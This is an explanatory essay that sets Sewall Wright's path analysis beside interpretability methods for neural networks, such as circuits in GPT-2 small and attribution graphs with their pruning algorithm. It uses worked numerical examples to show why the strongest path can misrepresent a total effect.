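# What path analysis teaches about reading a neural network from its strongest path

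## Path diagrams, neural networks and the idea of a strongest path

Path analysis is a statistical method for dividing the influence of one quantity on another among the routes that carry it. The American geneticist Sewall Wright devised it around 1918, and it is now used mainly within structural equation modelling (SEM), a family of techniques common in sociology, psychology and education research. Researchers who study artificial neural networks do something similar to explain how a network reached its output. They draw the computation as a graph, calculate a strength for each route through it, and explain the output by the strongest routes. The algebra is nearly the same, so a century of argument about path analysis is relevant to the newer practice, although some of the old objections are weaker when the object of study is a computer program.

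### Direct, indirect and total effects

A path diagram is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects. For example, exercise burns energy, which lowers weight, but it also makes people hungry, so they snack more, which raises weight. The diagram has arrows from exercise to weight, from exercise to snacks, and from snacks to weight. Each arrow has a coefficient, which is the change in the variable at its tip when the variable at its tail goes up by one unit and the other causes stay fixed. With invented numbers, an extra hour of exercise a week might lower a person's weight by 0.5 kg if they snack no more than before. The same hour might lead to two more snacks a week, and each weekly snack might add 0.1 kg.

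In a diagram without loops, a path is a chain of arrows from a cause to an outcome, and its strength is the product of the coefficients along it. The path through snacks has a strength of 2 × 0.1 = +0.2 kg. This is the indirect effect of exercise, which is the sum over all paths with more than one arrow (here there is only one). The direct effect, along the single arrow, is −0.5 kg. The total effect is the sum over all paths, −0.3 kg, which is the change the person would see on the scales.

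The strongest path is the one with the largest absolute strength, which here is the direct path. It has the same direction as the total effect of exercise but greatly overstates its size. If the hour of exercise had led to five snacks instead of two, the paths would have canceled out, leaving a total effect of zero despite the strong direct path.

### Wright's problem and the spread of his method

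Wright (1889–1988) came to the method through animal breeding. After a doctorate at Harvard, he joined the US Department of Agriculture. Crow's *Sewall Wright* (1994) reports that he took over a colony of guinea pigs there, some of them the product of many generations of brother-sister mating. He wanted to know how much of the variation in their piebald coats came from heredity and how much from the environment. Dong's *Wright's path analysis* (2024) explains that neither a controlled experiment nor correlations alone could answer this. Littermates resemble each other because they have the same parents and because they shared a womb, and a single correlation combines both effects. *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) quotes Wright's 1921 complaint that a correlation gives "merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence".

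Wright brought in knowledge from outside the data. He drew a diagram in which genes, the litter's common environment and accidents of development all act on the coat, and he took the genetic part from Mendel's laws. Then he wrote each observed correlation as a sum over the paths connecting the two animals, and solved the equations for the coefficients he could not observe. He estimated that in a randomly mating stock, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation and irregular development for 57.5%, which left almost nothing for the shared environment. He measured his coefficients in standard deviations and called them path coefficients. He meant them to show the relative importance of different causes, and used them that way.

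The clearest case is Wright (1925), *Corn and Hog Correlations*, a government bulletin on why hog production and prices rise and fall. According to Crow, Wright worked through 510 correlations himself, without a computer, and could explain 80% of the variance. His diagram, which Goldberger (1972) reprints in *Structural Equation Methods in the Social Sciences*, shows the most important influences as heavy lines, the middling ones as light lines and the weakest as broken lines. The strongest line, with a coefficient of −0.85, runs from the previous year's corn price to hog breeding, since farmers breed fewer hogs when feed is expensive. The broken lines have coefficients of 0.10 to 0.15 in absolute value. The diagram is an early example of focusing on the strong paths, though Wright was ranking single arrows and not whole chains.

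Crow writes that hardly anyone outside animal breeding used path analysis from 1920 to 1960. He attributes this partly to the work it demands, since the user must have a hypothesis and draw it before calculating anything. Dong adds that Karl Pearson, who dominated statistics, regarded causation as nothing more than perfect correlation, so a method that began by assuming causes had little appeal for his followers.

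Social scientists revived path analysis. Bollen, Fisher and colleagues (2022), in *Fifty Years of Structural Equation Modeling*, credit the sociologists Hubert Blalock, for a book on causal inference without experiments, and Otis Dudley Duncan, for a 1966 article that drew wide attention to Wright's technique. The economist Goldberger then criticized his own profession for ignoring Wright and arranged meetings between economists, sociologists and psychologists. At the first meeting, as Boker recounts in *The Reticular Action Model* (2018), the statistician Karl Jöreskog presented LISREL, a system that could fit many different models by one procedure. Modern structural equation modeling (SEM) grew out of this work. Sarstedt and Ringle (2020), in *Structural Equation Models*, describe SEM as a mixture of path analysis and data reduction, meaning that the diagram may include variables such as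 intelligence, which the analyst infers from several measured variables instead of measuring directly.

### Inside a transformer

Transformers, the design behind current language models, matter most for the comparison. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. In each layer, components read from the stream and add what they compute back into it.

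The two main kinds of component are attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one word assigns weights (its "attention") to that word and the ones before it, and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. MLPs transform the stream at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

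Since components add to the stream rather than overwrite it, the output of a head in an early layer is still available to all later layers. It can reach the logits directly, through one later component that reads it, or through a chain of several. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that every component in a transformer therefore has a bypass around it, which in the exercise example would be drawn as another arrow. The number of paths grows very fast with depth. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, count about 10<sup>28</sup> in a plain, non-transformer network of 12 layers with 128 units each. Nobody can read through that many, so some way of picking out the strong ones is close to necessary.

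The nodes in such a graph can be heads or neurons, but many researchers prefer features, which are directions in a network's activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. An attribution graph, for instance, links the features that are active on one prompt.

Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes the component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over a set of reference texts. Activation patching replaces the component's activity with the value it takes on a different input and measures how the network's output changes. Patching can be done in two directions, which can produce different results: noising puts a value from an altered prompt into the normal run to see what breaks, and denoising puts a value from the normal prompt into the altered run to see what recovers.

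### Mary, John and GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides a small, useful test case. It studied how GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure can find it by listing the names so far, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Across 100,000 examples, it scored the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, and this logit difference is the outcome that the researchers set out to explain.

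The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads with a direct effect on the logit difference, then for heads that act on those, and so on. To measure a head's effect, they replaced its activity with its activity on a matching sentence that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so there was no repeated name to detect. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups, where a circuit is a subset of components responsible for the behaviour.

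| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Act at the second "John", attend to the first, and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route, from the record left by the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
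| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name but lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Largely take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

With every other head replaced by its average activity, these 26 heads still produced 87% of the logit difference. The case is old and the model is tiny by present standards, but researchers still study it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes it as the closest thing to a known right answer in a realistic language model, because Wang and colleagues found the circuit by hand and ablated whole groups of heads as well as single ones. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

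### From the strongest path to an explanation

Researchers find the strongest path in a network and conclude that the network computes what that path does. They seldom state this inference outright, but it guides how they draw and read their graphs, so it needs examining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how a language model detects a concept that experimenters have planted in its activity, builds a graph of features and keeps only the nodes and edges above chosen thresholds. It describes the remaining graph as highlighting "the principal pathways" by which the planted concept affects the model's answer. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the approach to a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collider experiments. The effects of one first-layer head on later heads measured 1.19 to 1.45, those of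 a second head 0.85 to 0.90, and those of the relay heads on the final readout 0.68 to 0.75. The study infers a hierarchy of primary source, secondary source and relay from these sizes. The groups are statistically well separated, but the measure is the length of a change, which has no sign. It therefore cannot be used to tell whether two of these paths push the result in the same direction or in opposite directions.

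The strongest path explains most of a network's output if it is much stronger than all the others together and the contributions simply add. Ranking the paths does not establish either condition. In GPT-2 small, the three name mover heads have the largest direct effects in favour of "Mary", and the intact model may well answer "Mary" because these heads copy the name. Yet when Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Two other heads, the negative name movers, also have strong direct effects, but they work against the correct answer. An account built on the strongest helpful path would leave them out, and would also poorly predict what happens when that path is removed.

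Wright would have recognised the worry about what a path's number means, but he was in a much weaker position than someone reading a neural network. He could not observe his coefficients directly, so he had to estimate them from correlations and a hypothesis about which arrows existed. As Dong notes, a different diagram would have given different coefficients. Denis and Legerski conclude that a path analysis supports causal claims only where there are grounds for them from outside the statistics. In contrast, anyone who has a neural network's weight file can look up every connection and its exact value.

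Wright also could not intervene. He called the controlled experiment the ideal method of science, but added that causes of variation "often seem to be beyond control". Nobody can raise the same guinea pig in two different litters, but a researcher can run GPT-2 small on the same sentence any number of times, change the output of one head, and recompute everything downstream.

In a neural network, we can mostly tell whether an arrow exists, a question that caused Wright much difficulty, but we still have to choose what to treat as a node. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads and treated the MLPs as part of the connections between them. This gave them a circuit people can follow, but the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out.

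## How path analysis computes effects along paths

Once Wright had drawn a diagram, he turned it into equations, one for each variable with arrows pointing to it. The equations are linear, which means that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes. For a variable x<sub>0</sub> with two causes, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>, Wright, in *Statistical Methods in Biology* (1931), writes

x<sub>0</sub> = p<sub>02</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + p<sub>03</sub>x<sub>3</sub>

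Here p<sub>02</sub> is the path coefficient on the arrow from x<sub>2</sub> to x<sub>0</sub>. Wright measured every variable as a distance from its average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread). A coefficient of 0.5 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the cause raises the effect by half a standard deviation. Effects combine by the same rules in any units. Changing the units multiplies the effect along every path between the same two variables by the same constant, so it cannot change which of those paths is strongest, but it can change how the effects of different causes compare.

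The causes in a diagram seldom determine a variable completely, so analysts add a residual, an extra cause that stands for everything left out. Wright used the squared coefficients to measure how much of the variation each cause determines. If the causes are uncorrelated, the squares add up to one. For a guinea pig's coat, the coefficients are h for heredity, e for the environment that littermates share before birth and d for accidents of development, so h² + e² + d² = 1. The 42.2% that Wright attributed to heredity is h². Geneticists still write heritability as h², which *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* (2022), a textbook appendix, traces to one of Wright's diagrams.

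### The tracing rules

Wright found h, e and d from the observed correlations between relatives. He used the rule that the correlation between two variables equals the sum, over every route between them, of the product of the coefficients along that route. Unlike a path, a route may run against the arrows for part of the way. Three rules determine which routes count.

- A route goes back along the arrows for any number of steps, including none, and then forward. As Wright put it in a 1934 paper that Dong quotes, one may trace back and then forward "but never forward and then back".
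- It may cross at most one two-headed arrow, the symbol for a correlation that the analyst has not tried to explain. Crossing it takes the place of the turn from back to forward.
- It passes through each variable at most once.

There are three routes between the coats of two littermates. One starts at the first animal's coat, goes back to its heredity, to the sperm it came from and to the father's heredity, then forward through a different sperm to the second animal's heredity and coat. Another does the same through the mother and two eggs. The last goes back to the environment in the womb and forward again. Let b be the coefficient from a parent's heredity to a germ cell, and a the coefficient from the germ cell to the offspring's heredity. The product is then habbah for each genetic route and e × e for the womb. By Mendel's laws, ab is ½ in a randomly mating stock, so

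correlation between littermates = ¼h² + ¼h² + e² = ½h² + e²

Only one path connects a father's coat to his offspring's, running from his coat back to his heredity and then forward through one sperm. The product of the coefficients along it is hbah, or ½h². Subtracting this from the correlation between littermates therefore gives e², and h², e² and d² sum to one, which gives d². With Wright's estimates, the correlation between littermates is about 0.21, nearly all of it genetic.

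The ban on going forward and then back is easy to justify in this example, because such a route would run from the father forward to the offspring and back to the mother, and having offspring together does not make two guinea pigs look alike. If a breeder pairs animals with similar coats, however, the parents' coats are correlated, and the analyst draws a two-headed arrow between them. This adds a second route from the father's coat to the offspring's, which goes across to the mother's coat, back to her heredity and forward through an egg. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* shows that the correlation between parent and offspring then becomes ½h²(1 + m), where m is the correlation between mates. Compared with random mating (m = 0), this correlation doubles when mates match perfectly (m = 1) and falls to zero when they are perfect opposites (m = −1).

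The tracing rules are a shortcut for ordinary algebra. Take the equation for x<sub>0</sub>, multiply both sides by another variable x<sub>1</sub>, and average over all the animals. Since the variables are in standard deviations, the average product of any two is their correlation r, and the result is

r<sub>01</sub> = p<sub>02</sub>r<sub>12</sub> + p<sub>03</sub>r<sub>13</sub>

The correlation is now a sum with one term for each cause of x<sub>0</sub>. This works as long as x<sub>1</sub> is not an effect of x<sub>0</sub>. If it is, we start from the equation for x<sub>1</sub> instead. If x<sub>2</sub> has causes of its own, the same step replaces r<sub>12</sub> with another sum, and each term in it gains another coefficient. Repeating these substitutions multiplies the coefficients along each route, and the sums add the routes together.

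### Correlations and effects

The guinea pig formulas divide up a correlation, not an effect. The coats of father and offspring correlate at about 0.21, but the father's coat has no effect on the offspring's. Dyeing his coat black would not change theirs. The coats correlate because his genes influence both. To compute an effect, the analyst keeps only the routes that follow the arrows forward the whole way, which the previous section called paths.

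Alwin and Hauser (1975), in *The Decomposition of Effects in Path Analysis*, set out this distinction for sociologists. Besides the total effect, a correlation may include contributions from common causes and from causes that are correlated with each other. They point out that earlier accounts, including Duncan's 1966 article, had not separated total effects from total associations, and they credit Duncan among others with later corrections. From the start, though, Duncan presented path analysis as a way to interpret data and did not claim that it could discover causes.

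Alwin and Hauser use data on American men aged 35 to 44 in 1962 to estimate how a father's occupational status affects his son's income. Their diagram includes the son's education and occupation as intermediate steps. They fit a series of regressions instead of multiplying coefficients by hand. Each regression estimates the coefficient of every included variable with the others held fixed. When the regression includes only the father's status, the father's education and the number of siblings, the coefficient for the father's status is 0.1746, which is the total effect. Adding the son's education lowers it to 0.0903, so 0.0843 passes through education. Adding the son's occupation lowers it to 0.0492, which is the direct effect. They then split the effect through education into the part where schooling raises income through a better job and the part where it raises income in other ways.

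| Path from father's status to son's income | Strength | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.0492 | 28% |
| Through education | 0.0331 | 19% |
| Through education, then occupation | 0.0512 | 29% |
| Through occupation | 0.0411 | 24% |
| Total effect | 0.1746 | 100% |

"Direct" means only that the effect bypasses the two intermediate variables in this diagram. Alwin and Hauser note that other variables might carry some or all of it. Family connections, for example, could account for part of the 28%.

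### Four paths from X to Y

A smaller, invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow. X affects Y directly and through two intermediate variables, M1 and M2, and M1 also lowers M2. The coefficients are 0.8 from X to M1, 0.5 from X to M2, −0.4 from M1 to M2, 0.5 from M1 to Y, 0.6 from M2 to Y, and 0.1 from X to Y.

| Path | Calculation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| X → M1 → Y | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
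| X → M2 → Y | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| X → M1 → M2 → Y | 0.8 × (−0.4) × 0.6 | −0.192 |
| Total effect | | 0.608 |

We can check the total by raising X by one unit and working forward. M1 goes up by 0.8. M2 goes up by 0.5 because of X and down by 0.32 because of M1, a net rise of 0.18. Y then changes by 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.18, which is 0.608 again.

The strongest path runs through M1 and has a strength of 0.40. Someone who reported only this path would get the direction of the effect right but understate its size by about a third. They would miss the path through M2, which is three quarters as strong, and the negative path from M1 to Y. Missing the negative path matters most if somebody intervenes. Preventing M1 from responding to X lowers the effect by only 0.208, to 0.40, because it blocks the negative path as well as the strongest one. Someone who knew only the strongest path would expect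 the effect to fall by 0.40, to 0.208.

Inferring effects from correlations would be worse. If the coefficients are in standard deviations and the residuals are uncorrelated, the tracing rules give the correlations below.

| Pair | Total effect of the first on the second | Contribution of common causes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| M1 and Y | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
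| M2 and Y | 0.60 | 0.018 | 0.618 |
| X and Y | 0.608 | 0 | 0.608 |

M1 has a fairly strong negative effect on M2, yet the two are uncorrelated because X raises both by just enough to offset it. The correlation between M1 and Y is more than twice M1's effect on Y. X is the only variable whose correlation with Y equals its effect on Y, because nothing in the diagram influences X.

### The same calculation with a matrix

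Listing paths by hand soon becomes impractical. A matrix, a table of numbers with its own rule for multiplication, lets us compute effects along paths without listing them. The matrix of direct effects, B, has a column for each cause and a row for each effect.

| B | from X | from M1 | from M2 | from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to M1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to M2 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
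| to Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

To find the entry of B × B, or B<sup>2</sup>, for the effect of X on Y, multiply each number in the row for Y by the matching number in the column for X, and add the results:

0.1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.70

The two terms that are not zero are the two paths with exactly two arrows, 0.40 through M1 and 0.30 through M2. Every entry of B<sup>2</sup> is a sum over two-arrow paths in this way, and every entry of B<sup>3</sup> is a sum over three-arrow paths. Here the only entry of B<sup>3</sup> that is not zero is −0.192, from X to Y. B<sup>4</sup> is zero everywhere, because no path in the diagram has four arrows. The matrix of total effects is therefore

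T = B + B<sup>2</sup> + B<sup>3</sup>

and its entry for X and Y is 0.10 + 0.70 − 0.192 = 0.608.

There is also a formula that works for a diagram of any size. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere and acts like the number 1 in multiplication. Let S be the sum I + B + B<sup>2</sup> + B<sup>3</sup> + …, continued for as long as there are terms. Multiplying S by B shifts every term along by one place, so subtracting BS from S leaves only I. In symbols, (I − B)S = I, which means that S is the inverse of I − B. Since S counts I as well as the effects, the total effects are

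T = B + B<sup>2</sup> + B<sup>3</sup> + … = (I − B)<sup>−1</sup> − I

For the example, the formula gives the following matrix.

| T | from X | from M1 | from M2 | from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to M1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to M2 | 0.18 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| to Y | 0.608 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0 |

Subtracting B from T leaves the indirect effects. The indirect effect of X on Y is 0.508, and that of X on M2 is −0.32.

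Fox (1980), in *Effect Analysis in Structural Equation Models*, described efficient matrix methods for such calculations and extended them to variables in their original units and to diagrams with loops. But the matrix adds up paths of the same length without showing them separately. The 0.70 in B<sup>2</sup> could have come from one path of 0.70, or from paths of 2 and −1.3. Fox (1985), in *Effect Analysis in Structural-Equation Models II*, therefore extended the method to effects that pass through particular intermediate variables. A simple way to calculate such an effect is to replace the row for M1 with zeros, recalculate T, and subtract the new value from the original. The effect of X on Y drops from 0.608 to 0.40, so 0.208 passes through M1.

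### When the sum is valid

If the equations are linear and the diagram has no loops, the path strengths add up exactly to the total effect. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if the diagram is wrong or the coefficients are made up, as they are in the example above.

Linearity means that each coefficient stays the same whatever the values of the variables. If the effect of M1 on Y depended on the level of M2, no single coefficient would describe the arrow from M1 to Y, and the products of coefficients along the paths would no longer add up to the effect of a large change.

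Loops are less of an obstacle, because an infinite series can have a finite sum. Suppose that Y also raises M1, with a coefficient of 0.5. An increase in Y then returns to Y through M1 directly, with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and through M1 and M2, with a strength of 0.5 × (−0.4) × 0.6 = −0.12. In total, 0.13 of the increase returns each time round. The total effect of X on Y, after the system has settled, is 0.608 × (1 + 0.13 + 0.13² + …) = 0.608 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.70. The series converges only if the feedback dies out, or, in matrix terms, if every eigenvalue of B is smaller than 1 in absolute value. Otherwise the formula may still produce a number, but the number is meaningless. If a variable returned twice its own increase each time round, the formula would give 1 ÷ (1 − 2) = −1, although the variable would grow without limit. This problem doesn't arise within a single prediction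 of a transformer, because each layer receives input only from earlier ones.

The diagram also has to be correct, and the arithmetic can't show whether it is. The sociologist Kenneth Bollen warned in a 1989 textbook, which Denis and Legerski quote, that estimates of direct, indirect and total effects may all change when the analyst adds or removes a variable. Wright had given an example in 1931, using data that Burks had collected on about 100 Californian children living with their own parents and about 200 adopted children. Burks had measured the IQ of the children and the parents and graded each home. An ordinary regression, which treats the parents' IQ and the home as two direct causes of the child's IQ, gives the home a coefficient of +0.35 for the adopted children and −0.13 for the others. If these coefficients were effects, a better home would raise the IQ of adopted children and slightly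 lower the IQ of children living with their own parents.

Wright answered that those coefficients could not be interpreted biologically. The regression equations were good for prediction, but the parents' IQ is not a direct cause of the child's in the way the equations assume. He drew a different diagram, in which the home and the child's heredity act on the child's IQ, and the parents' IQ is only correlated with those two. In this diagram, the home has a coefficient of 0.29 for the adopted children. To solve the equations for the other children, he assumed that homes have a similar effect in both groups and that heredity was responsible for everything the home grade did not capture. The home's coefficient for these children is then about +0.27, whereas the regression gave −0.13. The assumption about heredity is a large one, and the exact figures depend on it. But the example shows that the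 same correlations can yield effects of opposite sign, even though the sums are exact in both diagrams.

### From an exact sum to an explanation

Even with the right diagram, the exact sum is a poor reason for choosing one path as the explanation. The equation 0.608 = 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 − 0.192 holds only with all four terms on the right, and only its size distinguishes the 0.40 from the others.

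A path's share of the total effect depends on how the share is calculated. Dividing each path's effect by the total effect gives 66% for the path through M1 alone, 49% for the path through M2 alone, 16% for the direct path and −32% for the negative path. Alwin and Hauser noticed that such shares can exceed 100% when effects oppose each other, and suggested dividing by the sum of the absolute values instead. That sum is 0.992, which reduces the share of the path through M1 alone to 40%. Both calculations are correct, but only the first gives the strongest path a majority, which seems to support calling it the main explanation.

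The ranking also depends on how finely the diagram divides the system into variables. Suppose M1 is really two variables, each carrying half of its influence. Splitting M1 in the diagram replaces the path of 0.40 with two paths of 0.20, so the path through M2, still 0.30, becomes the strongest. The system and the total effect stay the same.

Something similar happens in the data on fathers and sons. If we group the paths by their first step, those that start with the son's education clearly lead, with 48% of the effect. If we rank the four paths separately, the path through education and then occupation has the largest share, at 29%, but the direct path has 28%. Their strengths differ by only 0.002, and both are estimates from a sample, so the difference would be a weak basis for explaining the income gap. Whether to group the paths depends on the question. Someone considering a policy on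 schools has good reason to use the combined 48%, while someone studying how employers reward education needs separate figures for the two paths through education.

In a final example, the equation is true by definition. *Path, Causality, and Network Analysis* analyses the weight of 100 feral pigeons at 26 days old, which is their weight at 2 days plus their gains in each of the next four six-day periods. Each gram adds equally to the final weight, whenever the bird gained it. Yet the path coefficients, which are in standard deviations, range from 0.12 for the weight at 2 days to 0.76 for the gain between days 14 and 20. Squaring 0.76 gives about 58% of the variation in final weight, and the squares for the other four components add up to 109%. The total is 100% only because birds that gained a lot in one period tended to gain less in another, which subtracts 67%. The 58% is a correct term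 in this sum, but it doesn't mean that the other periods matter for only 42%.

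## How strong paths are found in neural networks

Researchers can look up every weight in a neural network, but they cannot find the strength of a path by just multiplying the weights along it, as Wright did. A transformer's components are not linear, so the effect of one on the next depends on the prompt. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. A path through such neurons would explain little even if we knew its strength.

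One way to avoid both problems is to build a linear approximation of the network for a single prompt, using units that are easier to interpret, and then rank the parts of the approximation. Another is to leave the network unchanged and alter the signal along chosen paths.

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic approximated the network. They studied an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

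Researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Its units are the features that will become nodes in the graph. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one layer. If the sum is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activation; otherwise the activation is zero. An active feature adds to the output of the MLP in its own layer and in every later layer. Training penalises errors in the imitation. It also penalises activity, so few features are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active per token.

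The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with features in place of its MLPs, on test prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The most likely next token was the same as the original model's only about half the time. For each prompt they want to explain, they therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

- They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, as a constant.
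- They freeze the attention patterns, so that every head keeps the attention weights it had when the original model read the prompt.
- They freeze the normalisation denominators, the numbers by which a transformer divides the residual stream to keep its size under control.

Every activation and logit now matches the original exactly on that one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point but becomes less accurate farther away.

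The freezing makes the connections between features linear. A signal from an earlier feature can reach a later one without passing through other features only if the model adds it to the residual stream, divides it by a fixed number, or has heads copy it with fixed attention weights. None of these operations depends on the size of the signal. Each unit of the earlier feature's activation therefore adds the same amount to the later feature's input. This amount is the virtual weight, and the edge weight is

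edge weight = activation of the source × virtual weight

The input to a feature is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The graph also has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the most likely next tokens. The error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing backward stops at them.

A single edge in an attribution graph may combine many routes, because the signal can travel through any sequence of attention heads and bypasses. A path in the graph therefore connects features, not the model's own components. The graph also shows what the heads moved but not why they attended where they did, which matters when features interact through attention.

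An edge weight is also different from a path coefficient. In the previous section's example with X, M1, M2 and Y, suppose X has an activation of 1, so M1 is 0.8, M2 is 0.18 and Y is 0.608. The coefficient from M2 to Y is 0.6, but the edge weight is 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108. The coefficient measures how Y would respond to a change in M2, while the edge weight measures how much M2's current value contributes to Y.

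Multiplying edge weights along a path gives the wrong strength. The edge from X to M2 has a weight of 0.5 and the next edge has a weight of 0.108, so their product is 0.054, but the path's strength is 0.30. The product is too small because it includes M2's activation of 0.18 as an extra factor. Dividing the first edge's weight by M2's total input, which is also 0.18, removes that factor and gives (0.5 ÷ 0.18) × 0.108 = 0.30.

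### The pruning algorithm

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues reduce it with an algorithm that starts from a matrix of edge weights, laid out like the matrix B in the previous section.

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide each row by its sum, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Call the result A.
3. Compute (I − A)<sup>−1</sup> − I, which equals A + A<sup>2</sup> + A<sup>3</sup> + … and so adds up all paths between each pair of nodes.
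4. Take the rows for the possible next tokens and average them, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to the token. This gives every node a single number, its influence on the output.
5. Sort the nodes by influence and go down the list, keeping nodes until they account for 80% of the summed influence.
6. Repeat the first four steps on the smaller graph. Score each edge by multiplying its entry in A by the influence of its target, and keep the highest-scoring edges, up to 98% of the total.

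Step 3 uses the path analysis formula for total effects, but it applies the formula to a different matrix, and the result has a different meaning. Suppose a walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing among the inputs at each node with probabilities proportional to their absolute edge weights. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

The table compares three measures for the four paths from X to Y. "Absolute share" is Alwin and Hauser's measure, which ignores the signs. "Influence" is the probability that the backward walk follows that path.

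| Path | Strength | Absolute share | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | 0.10 | 10% | 16% |
| X → M1 → Y | 0.40 | 40% | 66% |
| X → M2 → Y | 0.30 | 30% | 11% |
| X → M1 → M2 → Y | −0.192 | 19% | 7% |

The path through M2 alone is three quarters as strong as the strongest path, but has only a sixth of its influence. M2 receives 0.5 from X and −0.32 from M1, so its activation is low, which makes its edge to Y weak. Step 2 divides the credit for this edge between X and M1, as if both had increased M2's activation.

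The algorithm loses several properties of the original calculation, including direction and total effect. It counts a path that lowers the output in the same way as one that raises it. The influences of the paths from X add up to 100% here, and would do so even if the four paths had canceled out and X had no effect on Y.

The third loss is the ability to predict the effect of an intervention. M1 has an influence of 73%, but removing it lowers Y by only 34%, from 0.608 to 0.40. Removing the signs causes this mismatch, not the division. If we skip step 1 and divide each row by its ordinary sum, M1's score is exactly 34%, and the four paths get 16%, 66%, 49% and −32%, which are their true shares of the total effect.

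The reason for using absolute values is probably practical. When the inputs to a node nearly cancel, their sum is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce enormous shares. With absolute values, every share lies between 0 and 1. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which also avoids the problem but ignores inhibition.

A graph with three nodes before the output is too small for an 80% cut-off to make sense, but at 95% the algorithm would keep X and M1 and drop M2, which would remove the second-strongest path. In a real graph, the 80% isn't a share of the output, because several nodes on the same path each get credit for the same part of the output. Ameisen and colleagues say that the thresholds can be read as percentages of influence only "very roughly speaking", and that they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable.

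The choice considerably changes what a reader sees, including the size of the graph for a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score measures how much of the input to the influential nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Cut-off for nodes | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
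| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Reading the graph

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To interpret it, researchers look at texts that activate each feature, name the feature, and group features with similar roles into "supernodes". They group them by hand because Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that was good enough.

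In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The simplified graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, even though the model has to take the existing N into account. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which the graph does not show.

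Their graph for how Haiku adds 36 and 59 also contains several paths. One works out the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum, and the results combine into 95. To check this reading, the researchers set the features for a last digit of 6 to the negative of their normal values. Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the units column and kept the original tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a last digit of 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

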